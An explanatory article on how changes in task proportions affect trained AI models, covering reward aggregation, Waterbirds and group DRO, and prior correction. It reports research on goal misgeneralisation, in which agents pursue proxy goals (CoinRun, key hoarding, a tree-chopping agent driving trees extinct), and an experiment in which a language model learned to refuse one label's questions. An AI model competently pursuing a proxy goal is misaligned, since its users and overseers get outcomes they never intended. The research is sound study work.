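# When an AI model meets a different mix of tasks from the one it was trained on

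## What a task mixture is and what happens when it changes

A task mixture is the set of tasks an AI model is given, together with the share of each. Developers choose the mixture for training by deciding how many mathematics problems, programming exercises and requests with precise instructions to include. In deployment, users' requests form a different mixture, which no one chooses. A mixture shift is a change only in the tasks' shares between training and deployment, while the tasks themselves stay the same.

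Such shifts are routine. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, compared conversations on its Claude.ai website in November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break and partly because more casual users had signed up. The mix also changes within a week. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. No single set of training proportions could have matched deployment throughout, though these figures don't show that Claude did worse at weekends or in tax season.

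### Policies, rewards and training

A policy is the rule that turns what a model observes into what it does. For a game-playing program, the observation might be the screen and the action a button press. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a language model's prompt as the situation and its response as the action, with the policy giving the probability of each possible response to a prompt. In every case below, the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters.

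Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters by trial and error. The model produces a response, a grader gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. Supervised learning trains on worked examples, but reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to show the model a correct response. The grader can be a person, another model or an ordinary program. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open language model whose responses are graded by programs. These programs compare mathematical answers with known solutions, check whether responses obey formal constraints, and run code against test cases, rewarding the code only if it passes every test.

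Reward aggregation is the combining of several reward signals, or rewards from several tasks, into the one quantity that training increases. The standard method is to take a plain average. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) write the standard objective as the expected total reward on each task, averaged across tasks. Their policies also receive a label that identifies the current task, which chatbots usually don't get.

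Developers of language models can give tasks unequal shares of the training data. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists two training mixtures for one language model, each of roughly 260,000 prompts in six domains. Tool use, in which the model calls other programs, makes up 14% of one mixture and 12% of the other; instruction following makes up 19% and 21%. One dataset, of hard mathematics problems that the model solves by running Python code, counts under both code and mathematics, so the division into tasks depends partly on how developers categorize the data. A task's effective weight (how much it changes the model during training) can also differ from its share of the data.

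### What a shift does to the average score

Suppose a model meets several tasks, where p₁ is the share of the first task and s₁ the model's score on it, and so on. The average score is the sum over tasks of share times score:

average = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Now freeze the policy, meaning that nobody trains it any further, and let the shares move from p to q while the score on each task stays where it was. The average changes by the sum of new share minus old share, times score:

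change = (q₁ − p₁)s₁ + (q₂ − p₂)s₂ + … + (qₖ − pₖ)sₖ

Shares always add up to one, so whatever share one task gains, the others lose. A policy with the same score on every task therefore has the same average under any mixture. With two tasks, the average changes by the share that moved times the gap between the two scores.

In a hypothetical example, the training mix is 90% task A and 10% task B, while the deployment mix is 30% task A and 70% task B. A developer has two candidate policies, X and Y.

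| Policy | Score on A | Score on B | Average in training | Average in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 63.5% |
| Y | 90% | 85% | 89.5% | 86.5% |

A developer who chooses by the training average keeps policy X, which is ahead of Y by one point. In deployment X is behind by 23 points, because 60 percentage points of the mixture have moved from task A to task B. X scores 45 points lower on B than on A, so its average drops by 0.6 × 45 = 27 points. Y scores only 5 points lower on B, so its average drops by 3. The two policies tie when task A makes up 87.5% of the mixture, and its share in training was only slightly above that.

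If deployment had been 90% task A, X would have been the better choice, and Y would have scored a point lower. Developers face this tradeoff with real models. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) introduces a version of GRPO, a standard training algorithm, that puts extra weight on whichever task the model does worst. The paper reports that increasing this weight consistently raised the score on the weakest task and lowered the average. At the strong setting for which it gives figures, accuracy on the weakest task was 16% higher than with standard GRPO. Whether that gain is worth the lower average depends on how much developers know about the deployment mixture.

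### Why a frozen policy does not react to the proportions

A frozen policy that can tell its tasks apart does the same thing on each task whatever the proportions, because it receives one prompt or one screen at a time, and that input doesn't include the overall proportions. Policy X, for example, gets half of the B tasks right whether they are a tenth of its work or most of it.

Statisticians made a version of this argument before language models existed. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, considers a model that predicts a person's risk of lung cancer from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit but not the risk that goes with it, so the prediction for someone with a given habit should stay the same. Storkey also describes something very close to a mixture shift, called "mixture component shift", in which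 data come from several sources and only the proportions change, while each source stays the same. Storkey observes that this change matters less for prediction when the sources are easier to distinguish.

The same chapter gives two limits to this argument. First, a model too simple to fit all its data has to compromise, and the compromise will favor whatever was common in training. Second, if the input does not reveal which source it came from, the best prediction depends on how common each source is. For example, a spam filter faced with an ambiguous email should lean towards "spam" if most email is spam. If the same filter is moved unchanged to an inbox with little spam, it will still classify that email the same way, but the classification is less likely to be correct.

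A language model's prompt can include everything said earlier in a conversation, so a change in task proportions can show up in the prompt itself. If a user has asked ten legal questions in a row, the model's input on the eleventh includes the first ten. The policy may well respond to such a change, because the change alters what the policy observes.

### How the training mixture still matters

Changing the mix of tasks at deployment doesn't alter a frozen policy, but the training mix helped shape it, most commonly by giving some tasks too little practice. Corrado and colleagues argue that when developers give every task the same amount of practice, easy tasks get more than they need and hard ones too little, so the agent can have a high average score while doing badly on the hard tasks. They propose giving the most practice to the tasks furthest from a target score. Without a remedy like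 this, a change in the mixture can expose a weakness that the average concealed, as it does with Policy X.

A change in the mixture can also affect behavior when inputs are ambiguous, because a policy that can't identify the task may fall back on whatever was common in training. It can also matter if the model has learned a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. The training mixture affects how often the model meets cases where the two goals call for different actions.

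Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on behaviour in another, and it often helps. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared language models trained jointly on five domains with models made by merging separately trained specialists. It found that joint training caused little interference between tasks, and that the domains that rely on reasoning improved one another considerably.

Transfer can also do harm. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put one of two labels, A or B, in front of multiple-choice science questions. They used supervised learning to teach a small language model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the opposite. The resulting model acted as each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning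 to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, even though the same questions appeared under both labels.

Training had changed which character the model answered as. Alice earns more reward on A, so training on A made the model answer as Alice nearly every time, and it therefore refused on B, as Alice does. Training on B instead produced a model that answered as Bob and refused on A. The researchers created this link between the two labels by hand, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often ordinary training produces it. It also shows that being able to tell tasks apart doesn't prevent the failure by itself, because this model used that ability to refuse on only one of them.

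Finally, developers may resume training on a new mixture. The policy is then no longer frozen, and the new shares act on it directly.

### Mixture shifts, coverage gaps and changed reward weights

A mixture shift changes the shares of tasks that were already in the model's training. A coverage gap is a kind of task or situation that occurs in deployment but was absent, or nearly absent, from the relevant training. The difference matters because calculating the average requires a score for every task, and a developer can measure those scores in advance for a mixture shift but not for a situation that nobody thought of.

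The words "relevant training" are there because models are trained in several stages. *Apertus 1.5* used tens of thousands of prompts on mathematics and on instruction following in its reinforcement learning run, and 13,000 on code. It left out tool-use prompts because the servers that hosted the tools had become a bottleneck. The released models can still use tools because they learned from examples in an earlier supervised stage, so the coverage gap is in reinforcement learning and not in training as a whole.

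Barzdukas and colleagues also created an artificial coverage gap, using six labels and twenty characters. Each character answers under three of the labels and refuses under the other three. After reinforcement learning on A, D and F, accuracy was roughly 60% under those labels and zero under B, C and E. A developer who tested only on the training labels would have seen only improvement.

The boundary between a shift and a gap is blurry. A task with a share of one in a hundred thousand is technically part of the mixture but might as well be missing. The boundary also depends on how finely one divides the tasks. The share of programming tasks can stay steady while users move from a language that was common in training to one that hardly appeared.

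Developers can also change the reward weights, which set how much each reward counts in the total, without changing the prompts. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for politeness, and a second scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on politeness, the first answer has the higher total, 0.80 to 0.74. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the second has the higher total, 0.78 to 0.70, and training will now push the model towards it.

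Changing the weight on a task's reward is different from a mixture shift, but the two are easy to confuse because the training total multiplies each task's share by its reward weight. Doubling a task's reward weight has the same effect on that total as doubling its number of prompts and leaving the other tasks alone. After release, users change the shares every day, but a frozen policy receives no reward, so new reward weights can affect it only through more training.

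Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate such cases by which part of the interaction changed (the starting situations, what the agent observes, how its actions are carried out, how the world responds, or the reward) and by whether it changed before deployment, during continued interaction, or both. For a chatbot, a mixture shift is a change in the starting situations, and new reward weights are a change in the reward. In the benchmarks and small grid-world experiments they examined, learning methods ranked differently depending on which part changed, so robustness to one kind of shift is poor evidence of robustness to another.

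### What "unpredictable" can mean

When people say that a model becomes unpredictable if its task mixture changes, they can mean at least three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One meaning is that the average score goes down. Policy X loses 27 points, a figure anyone could have calculated in advance from its two task scores and the new shares. The developer didn't predict those shares because they depend on which tasks users bring.

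Another meaning is unforeseen behaviour, where the model acts on some task in a way that no test had revealed. Coverage gaps and proxy goals can both lead to this, and so can a task so rare in testing that nobody looked at it separately. Better arithmetic doesn't help, because nobody knows what the policy does on that task. The behaviour may still be regular. For example, the model that answered as Alice refused B-labelled questions every time.

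The remaining meaning is instability while training continues. Only a policy that is still learning can be unstable in this sense, and the risk is greater if its actions affect which situations it meets next. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to chop trees in a simple grid world without ever resetting the world. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left standing. Early on, the agent was so clumsy that chopping better always increased its reward. Its progress then changed the situations it faced. It became good enough to fell nearly every tree, and reward collapsed to almost nothing for a long stretch before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could not recover.

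Continued training can also fail by fixing only the period it covers, so that the model is always behind. In a further experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues labelled questions by year and trained a model first on 2025 and then on 2026. Each round restored accuracy on that year's questions, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. The zero follows from the design, because none of the characters they had planted answered 2027 questions. A developer who retrains on last month's conversations would still want to rule out this pattern.

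### The hypothesis of internal reward aggregation

Reward aggregation as defined above happens in the developers' training code. Internal reward aggregation is the hypothesis that a trained model also has its own learned weighting of the things that earned it reward, and acts on their combination. If so, the weighting might fit the training mixture but suit other situations badly. For example, a model that had learned to trade accuracy against agreeableness at a certain rate would apply the same rate in conversations where nobody would have chosen it.

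A drop in the average score is not evidence that a model has an internal weighting of rewards. Policy X would get the same scores in the table whether it had such a weighting or just two unrelated skills, one good and one mediocre. A frozen weighting wouldn't react to the task proportions either. The main rival explanation is that the model has a collection of habits, each tied to a recognisable context, and no common scale for comparing them. Alice and Bob are habits of this kind, and they produce a dramatic failure without any weighing of rewards.

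To tell the two apart, researchers need situations that training never contained, in which things that were rewarded separately now compete. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on agents that had learned to reach particular objects in mazes. They placed two objects in a maze, recorded which one an agent reached first, and repeated this for many pairs. Then they gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores on some of the pairs, and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. Accurate predictions count in favour of internal reward aggregation, because the hypothesis requires a common scale. Circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A) would count against it, as would choices that flip with irrelevant details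 of the setting.

This is only modest support, though. A score for each object summarises an agent's choices, and an agent could choose consistently because certain shapes catch its attention, without anything inside it that resembles a sum of rewards. The evidence would be much stronger if researchers retrained a model with different reward weights and its trade-offs in unfamiliar situations changed to match, because that would link the model's scale to the training total. If the new weights changed behaviour only in the contexts where training had applied them, the habits explanation would look better. The hypothesis would have direct support if researchers found a quantity inside the network that tracked the combined value of the options, and could change the model's choices across many tasks by altering it.

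## Image classifiers trained on lopsided groups

An image classifier is the simplest system in which researchers can change the proportions of a mixture and nothing else. It labels each picture it receives, and the label does not affect which picture comes next. Researchers in this field call the parts of a mixture "groups" and a change in their proportions a "subpopulation shift". Their equivalent of worst-task performance is "worst-group accuracy", the classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

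### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced the Waterbirds dataset, which researchers still use, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The classifier had to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appeared on water and 95% of landbirds on land. In the test images, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

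Of the 4,795 training images, about 73% showed landbirds on land, 22% waterbirds on water and 4% landbirds on water. Only 56 images, or 1%, showed waterbirds on land.

The researchers started from a standard image network, ResNet-50, and trained it in the usual way, by minimising the average error over all the training images. It scored 97.3% on test images when the groups were weighted by their shares of the training data. Its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%, on a task where a coin toss gets 50%. That group made up 1% of the images, so its 40% error rate lowered the average by less than half a percentage point. If half the pictures in deployment were waterbirds on land, the same network, without retraining, could average at most 80%.

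The network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so too little training on this rare group doesn't seem to explain its errors. It had fitted those images in a way that didn't work for new ones.

### How group distributionally robust optimisation works

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. The average loss can't exceed the highest group loss, whatever the mix of groups, so keeping the highest loss low protects against any change in that mix.

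The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues introduced goes as follows:

1. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Pick a group at random, take a training image from it and compute the loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to one again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that image, multiplying the size of the adjustment by the group's weight.
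5. Go back to step 2.

A group with high loss gets more weight, so it changes the network more until the group's loss falls. Every training image needs a group label, but the network doesn't receive these labels when it classifies new images.

With default training settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA, the same as ordinary training. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. After the researchers tuned the settings for every method, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst Waterbirds group, against 63.7% for ordinary training. Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, so a real network presents the same trade-off as policies X and Y.

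### Why reweighting alone did little

A simpler remedy is to multiply each image's loss by a fixed weight, so that rare groups count as much as common ones. In Waterbirds, each waterbird on land would count about sixty times as much as each landbird on land. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tried such weights on a range of networks and datasets. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the classes in its training data.

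Giving a group a large weight in the training code can have little effect, mostly because a large network can bring the loss on every training image close to zero, and multiplying that loss by sixty still leaves it close to zero. Many different parameter settings fit all the training images, and the group weights have little influence on which one training reaches. Group DRO gained nothing on CelebA with default settings for the same reason.

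In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue that the network relies on the background because training favours solutions that require memorising few examples. A network that relies on the background gets 95% of the birds right and has to memorise only the exceptions. Relying on the bird can require more memorising if the bird is harder to recognise than the background. Their experiments fit this account. With reweighting on CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while networks large enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%. In artificial data with equal groups, larger networks were no longer at a disadvantage.

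For large networks, discarding images from the common groups worked much better than reweighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. Once the exceptions are no longer rare, a model can't classify nearly all the training images correctly from the background alone.

The other remedy is regularisation, which stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by penalising large parameters or ending training early. By itself, this can reduce accuracy on rare groups. Under a strong penalty, ordinary training scored only 21.3% on the worst Waterbirds group, because when a network can't fit everything, the rare cases are the first it gets wrong. Group DRO with the same penalty scored 84.6%, and 90.5% when the researchers added an allowance for how easily small groups overfit.

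Fixed weights do affect regularised networks. In the tuned comparison, reweighting reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, close to group DRO. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, reweighting reached 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasised a rare group on MultiNLI, whereas group DRO lowers a group's weight once its loss is no longer high.

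### Training proportions as a prior

Every picture in Waterbirds shows whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. But when an input is ambiguous, like the email the spam filter had to classify, Bayes' rule shows how much the training proportions matter.

Suppose an input x could come from class A or class B. The probability that it comes from A is:

P(A | x) = P(x | A)P(A) / [P(x | A)P(A) + P(x | B)P(B)]

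P(A) and P(B), the shares of the two classes, are called the prior. Suppose an input x is four times as likely under B as under A. If the training mix is 90% A and 10% B, multiplying each share by its relative likelihood gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for B. The probability of A is then 0.9/1.3, or 69%, so the best guess is A even though x is more likely under B. If the deployment mix is 30% A and 70% B, the products are 0.3 and 2.8, and the probability of B is 2.8/3.1, or 90%.

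A frozen classifier will keep answering A, and it will be wrong nine times in ten on inputs like this one. More training data in the old proportions wouldn't help, because 69% was the correct probability for those proportions.

There is a correction that needs no retraining. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the formula, which was already well known. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the new share divided by the old share, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

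new P(A | x) ∝ old P(A | x) × new share of A / old share of A

In the example, A gets 0.69 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.23 and B gets 0.31 × 0.7/0.1 = 2.17. After rescaling the two values to sum to 1, B has a probability of about 90%, as it should.

The new shares are often unknown, so Saerens and colleagues proposed a loop to estimate them. It starts with the training shares, corrects the probabilities for all the new inputs, takes the average corrected probability of each class as the new estimate of its share, and repeats until the estimates settle. They tested it on artificial data with a network trained on two equal classes. When one class fell to 10% of the test data, the loop estimated its share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%. When the shares hadn't changed, the correction lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

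The formula assumes that only the class shares have changed and that the inputs within each class look the same as before. It also needs reasonably accurate probabilities from the classifier. Waterbirds breaks the first assumption if the classes are "waterbird" and "landbird". Moving waterbirds from water to land changes what a typical waterbird picture looks like but not the number of waterbirds, so the formula makes no correction. The assumption holds if the classes are the four combinations of bird and background, but the classifier would then have to give good probabilities for all four.

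### Where these methods now stand

On Waterbirds, newer methods slightly outperform group DRO. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) keeps the features from an ordinarily trained network and replaces its final layer with a set of small classifiers trained to use different features. Worst-group accuracy reached 94.1% without group labels. But the small classifiers are trained on held-out images, which in Waterbirds show each type of bird equally often on land and water, so some of the gain probably comes from data in which the background doesn't predict the bird.

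Other datasets are harder. These figures from To and colleagues all come from methods that had no group labels:

| Dataset | Ordinary training, worst group | New method, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Living17 (animal photographs) | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied settings) | 33.3% | 50.0% |

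In Living17 and NICO++, the test data contain attributes that were missing from training, so the shift in these datasets is partly a gap in coverage. Reweighting the training data cannot increase the influence of a group with no training examples.

Better pretrained networks haven't removed the problem either. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared four pretrained image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 20% to 84%. They also let classifiers output a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. In one setting, the sets contained the right label for 89% of all test images but for only 51% of waterbirds on land. Using a separate confidence threshold for each group raised the 51% to 85% without retraining. But there are only two labels, so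 a set containing both always includes the right one and gives the user no information. More accurate classifiers still matter, because they tend to produce smaller sets once each group has its own threshold.

Group DRO also guarantees nothing if the makeup of the groups changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy when researchers changed the mix of species within the rare Waterbirds group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, on an income-prediction task where the groups had shifted, worst-group accuracy was 8% for ordinary training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for a variant that allows for such changes. Group DRO still helped a great deal, but 56% is far below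 its results on the original Waterbirds.

### Should training proportions match deployment?

*Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a developer who knows the deployment mix should usually train on a different one, even when the tasks are unrelated.

Their example is a student with 100 hours to prepare for an exam that is 90% European history and 10% Chinese history. Suppose the error rate on each topic is one divided by the hours spent on it. With n₁ hours on European history and n₂ on Chinese history, the expected error is:

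error = 0.9/n₁ + 0.1/n₂

Dividing study hours in the exam's proportions, 90 to 10, gives an error of 0.9/90 + 0.1/10 = 2.0%. An extra hour on a topic reduces the total error by roughly the topic's exam share divided by the square of the hours already spent on it, so the first hours on a neglected topic reduce the error more than the ninetieth hour on a familiar one. The error is lowest when an extra hour on either topic would reduce it equally. This happens when hours are proportional to the square root of the exam share, which gives a split of 75 to 25 and an error of 0.9/75 + 0.1/25 = 1.6%, a fifth lower.

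The same formula shows what happens if the exam changes to 30% European and 70% Chinese history after the student has finished studying:

| Hours (European : Chinese) | Error on the 90:10 exam | Error on the 30:70 exam |
|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| 75 : 25 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 50 : 50 | 2.0% | 2.0% |

With this learning curve, studying each subject for equal hours earns the same score on the original exam as dividing the hours to match the exam's proportions, and that score stays the same if the proportions change. Someone who is unsure what mix of tasks a model will meet in deployment therefore has little reason to match the expected mix.

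The benefit depends on how quickly practice reduces error. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the hours, the best split is about 81 to 19, and the error drops only from 12.65% to 12.29%. Medvedev and colleagues prove that with three or more independent tasks, some mismatch helps for almost every test mix, as long as practice changes the error on at least one task.

They also trained a small language model to apply chains of simple functions, with some functions far more common than others. When they replaced 30% of the training data with drills that covered all the functions equally, the model reached the same error with roughly 40% as much data. The drills used one function at a time, so some of that gain may come from the simpler format.

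The groups in the training data don't have to be exactly equal in size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 343 mixes of four groups and tested them on equal shares of each group. On each of their datasets, many lopsided mixes matched or beat the balanced one. In their mathematical model, balanced training reached 92.1% accuracy and the best tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%, so accuracy changes little near the best mix. Collecting more of a rare group helps up to a point, but going from nearly equal to exactly equal shares may not be worth the expense.

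Evening out the classes during training can also hurt performance. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (2023) examined a training method whose gains came partly from this balancing. When the researchers swapped the training and test periods of a yearbook dataset, the test classes became less balanced than the training classes, and the methods that had helped now made performance worse.

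The exam example is compatible with Bayes' rule, even though a model trained on the wrong proportions learns the wrong prior. Medvedev and colleagues assume that training on one task doesn't affect the others, which rules out inputs that could belong to more than one task. When inputs are ambiguous, a developer can train on more even proportions so that the model learns the rare cases, then adjust its probabilities to match the deployment proportions. Medical researchers already do something similar. Saerens and colleagues describe a study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people, so the model's outputs must then be adjusted to the disease's real frequency.

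### What carries over to policies that act

The arithmetic of averages also applies directly to mixes of tasks, as does the gap between a task's nominal weight and its effective weight. Developers of language models already use methods related to group DRO that prioritize the weakest task. Designers of game-playing agents often prefer minimax regret, which compares each score with the best achievable score, so that impossible levels don't take up all the training.

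A policy also learns a prior from its training mix, but the correction used for classifiers mostly doesn't work for policies. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the correction formula rescales those probabilities. A policy outputs probabilities for actions, and its estimate of which task it faces, if it has one, is somewhere inside the network. Multiplying an action's probability by a ratio of task shares makes no sense when the same action is useful in several tasks. Unlike a classifier, though, a policy can sometimes resolve the ambiguity, for example by asking the user what they meant.

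Assuming fixed groups is a bigger problem, because a policy's actions can change which situations it meets and therefore each group's share, as the tree-chopping experiment showed. Training data in reinforcement learning also come from the policy's own attempts, so giving a task extra weight is of little use if none of the attempts succeed.

The case for mismatched proportions is weaker for policies as well. Its proof assumes that practice on one task neither helps nor hurts another, and the Alice and Bob experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) reports a direct test in which three methods adjusted the proportions of mathematics, logic and science prompts while a language model learned by reinforcement learning. Over 12 repeated runs, their average scores were between 0.16 and 0.61 points above that of a fixed, equal mix, and none of the differences was clearly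 distinguishable from zero. The test covered one model and three domains and used an equal mix as the comparison, so it doesn't show that proportions are unimportant.

None of this is evidence for internal reward aggregation. The Waterbirds network learned to weight two clues to a single right answer, the bird and the background, in a way that suited its training mixture, but it had no competing rewards to combine. The prior does suggest a rival explanation, though. A model that seems to value one kind of reward too highly may just be guessing that it faces the task that was most common in training. Researchers can check this by telling the model clearly which task it faces, which should correct a wrong guess but leave a learned trade-off between rewards in place.

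## Game-playing agents trained where the wrong goal also worked

The Waterbirds network relied on backgrounds because the background nearly always matched the right answer in training. Game-playing agents can make a similar mistake about which goal to pursue. If an unintended goal earned the same reward as the intended one throughout training, an agent may skilfully pursue the unintended goal in deployment.

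### The CoinRun experiment

In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the right end. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind, then tested them on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

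In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end had always happened together, so the reward never favoured one over the other. In the new levels, the agents showed goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of a proxy goal (here, reaching the end) where it differs from the intended one (reaching the coin). Koch and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of this behaviour in neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They say an agent has a goal if assuming so helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not anything inside the network represents that goal.

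A network is more likely to learn a proxy if it is simpler than the intended goal, is easier to predict, or occurs more often than the reward. Koch and colleagues suspect that agents in CoinRun learned a proxy because it was simpler, since an agent can finish a level by moving as far right as possible. They also trained agents to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered them a yellow star and a red gem. Neither colour nor shape was obviously the simpler goal, and nothing in training had settled which one mattered, but the agents almost always went to the star.

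### Why this differs from incompetence

A model that can't cope with a new situation usually achieves very little, good or bad, whereas one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do harm. Shah and colleagues compared these two failures in an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing or moves at random in this game usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When they swapped the expert for one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe its own rewards, so it did worse than if it had done nothing.

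Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the model must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Otherwise the failure counts as a loss of capability. Koch and colleagues later added a formal test that compares whether an agent's path is better explained by the agent heading for some goal or by a device reacting to whatever was in front of it. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a simulated policy heading reliably for the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that got lost. Koch and colleagues' definition also requires the reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define "low".

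That omission matters because a misgeneralising agent can still score well. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* (2023) and found that the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A scripted agent that only moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent probably collected most of its coins because they were in its way, and its extra 3.6 percentage points could come entirely from being better at staying alive.

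### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random position 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The higher the share, the less often agents ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) presented the same results online. One reader noticed that randomizing the coin's position 2% of the time had already cut these failures to about a third, but that agents died or got stuck more often. The reader suggested that an agent trained with a few randomly placed coins might learn that moving right isn't enough without gaining the skill to do anything harder.

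Another way to separate the two goals is to vary every level slightly. The recordings on *coinrun videos* include an agent trained with the coin always somewhere in the right-hand fifth of the level. It learned to fetch the coin anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one. An agent that ignores the coin loses reward even when the coin is only a short distance from the end, so the goal an agent learns depends on more than the share of unusual levels.

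### Hoarded keys and internal weightings

In CoinRun, the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training. In Koch and colleagues' other well-known experiment, Keys and Chests, the match was imperfect. The agent moves through a maze collecting keys and uses one key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent did well by collecting every key it could. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

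In the test mazes, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless to them. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

Shah and colleagues found a milder version in a grid world where agents earn reward for apples and lose it when a monster catches them. Shields protect against monsters but earn nothing. An agent trained on games of 25 steps nearly always had monsters nearby, so shields were worth collecting. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters early and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were around. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced situations without monsters, and they behaved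 almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200.

Either internal reward aggregation or a fixed routine could explain these results. An agent would hoard keys or shields if it had learned an internal scale on which they counted for something because they used to lead to reward. But the same reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post suggested that the agent might just be following the rule "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which would also produce hoarding. Both experiments changed the situations agents met but not the rewards, so they can't distinguish a learned scale from a routine.

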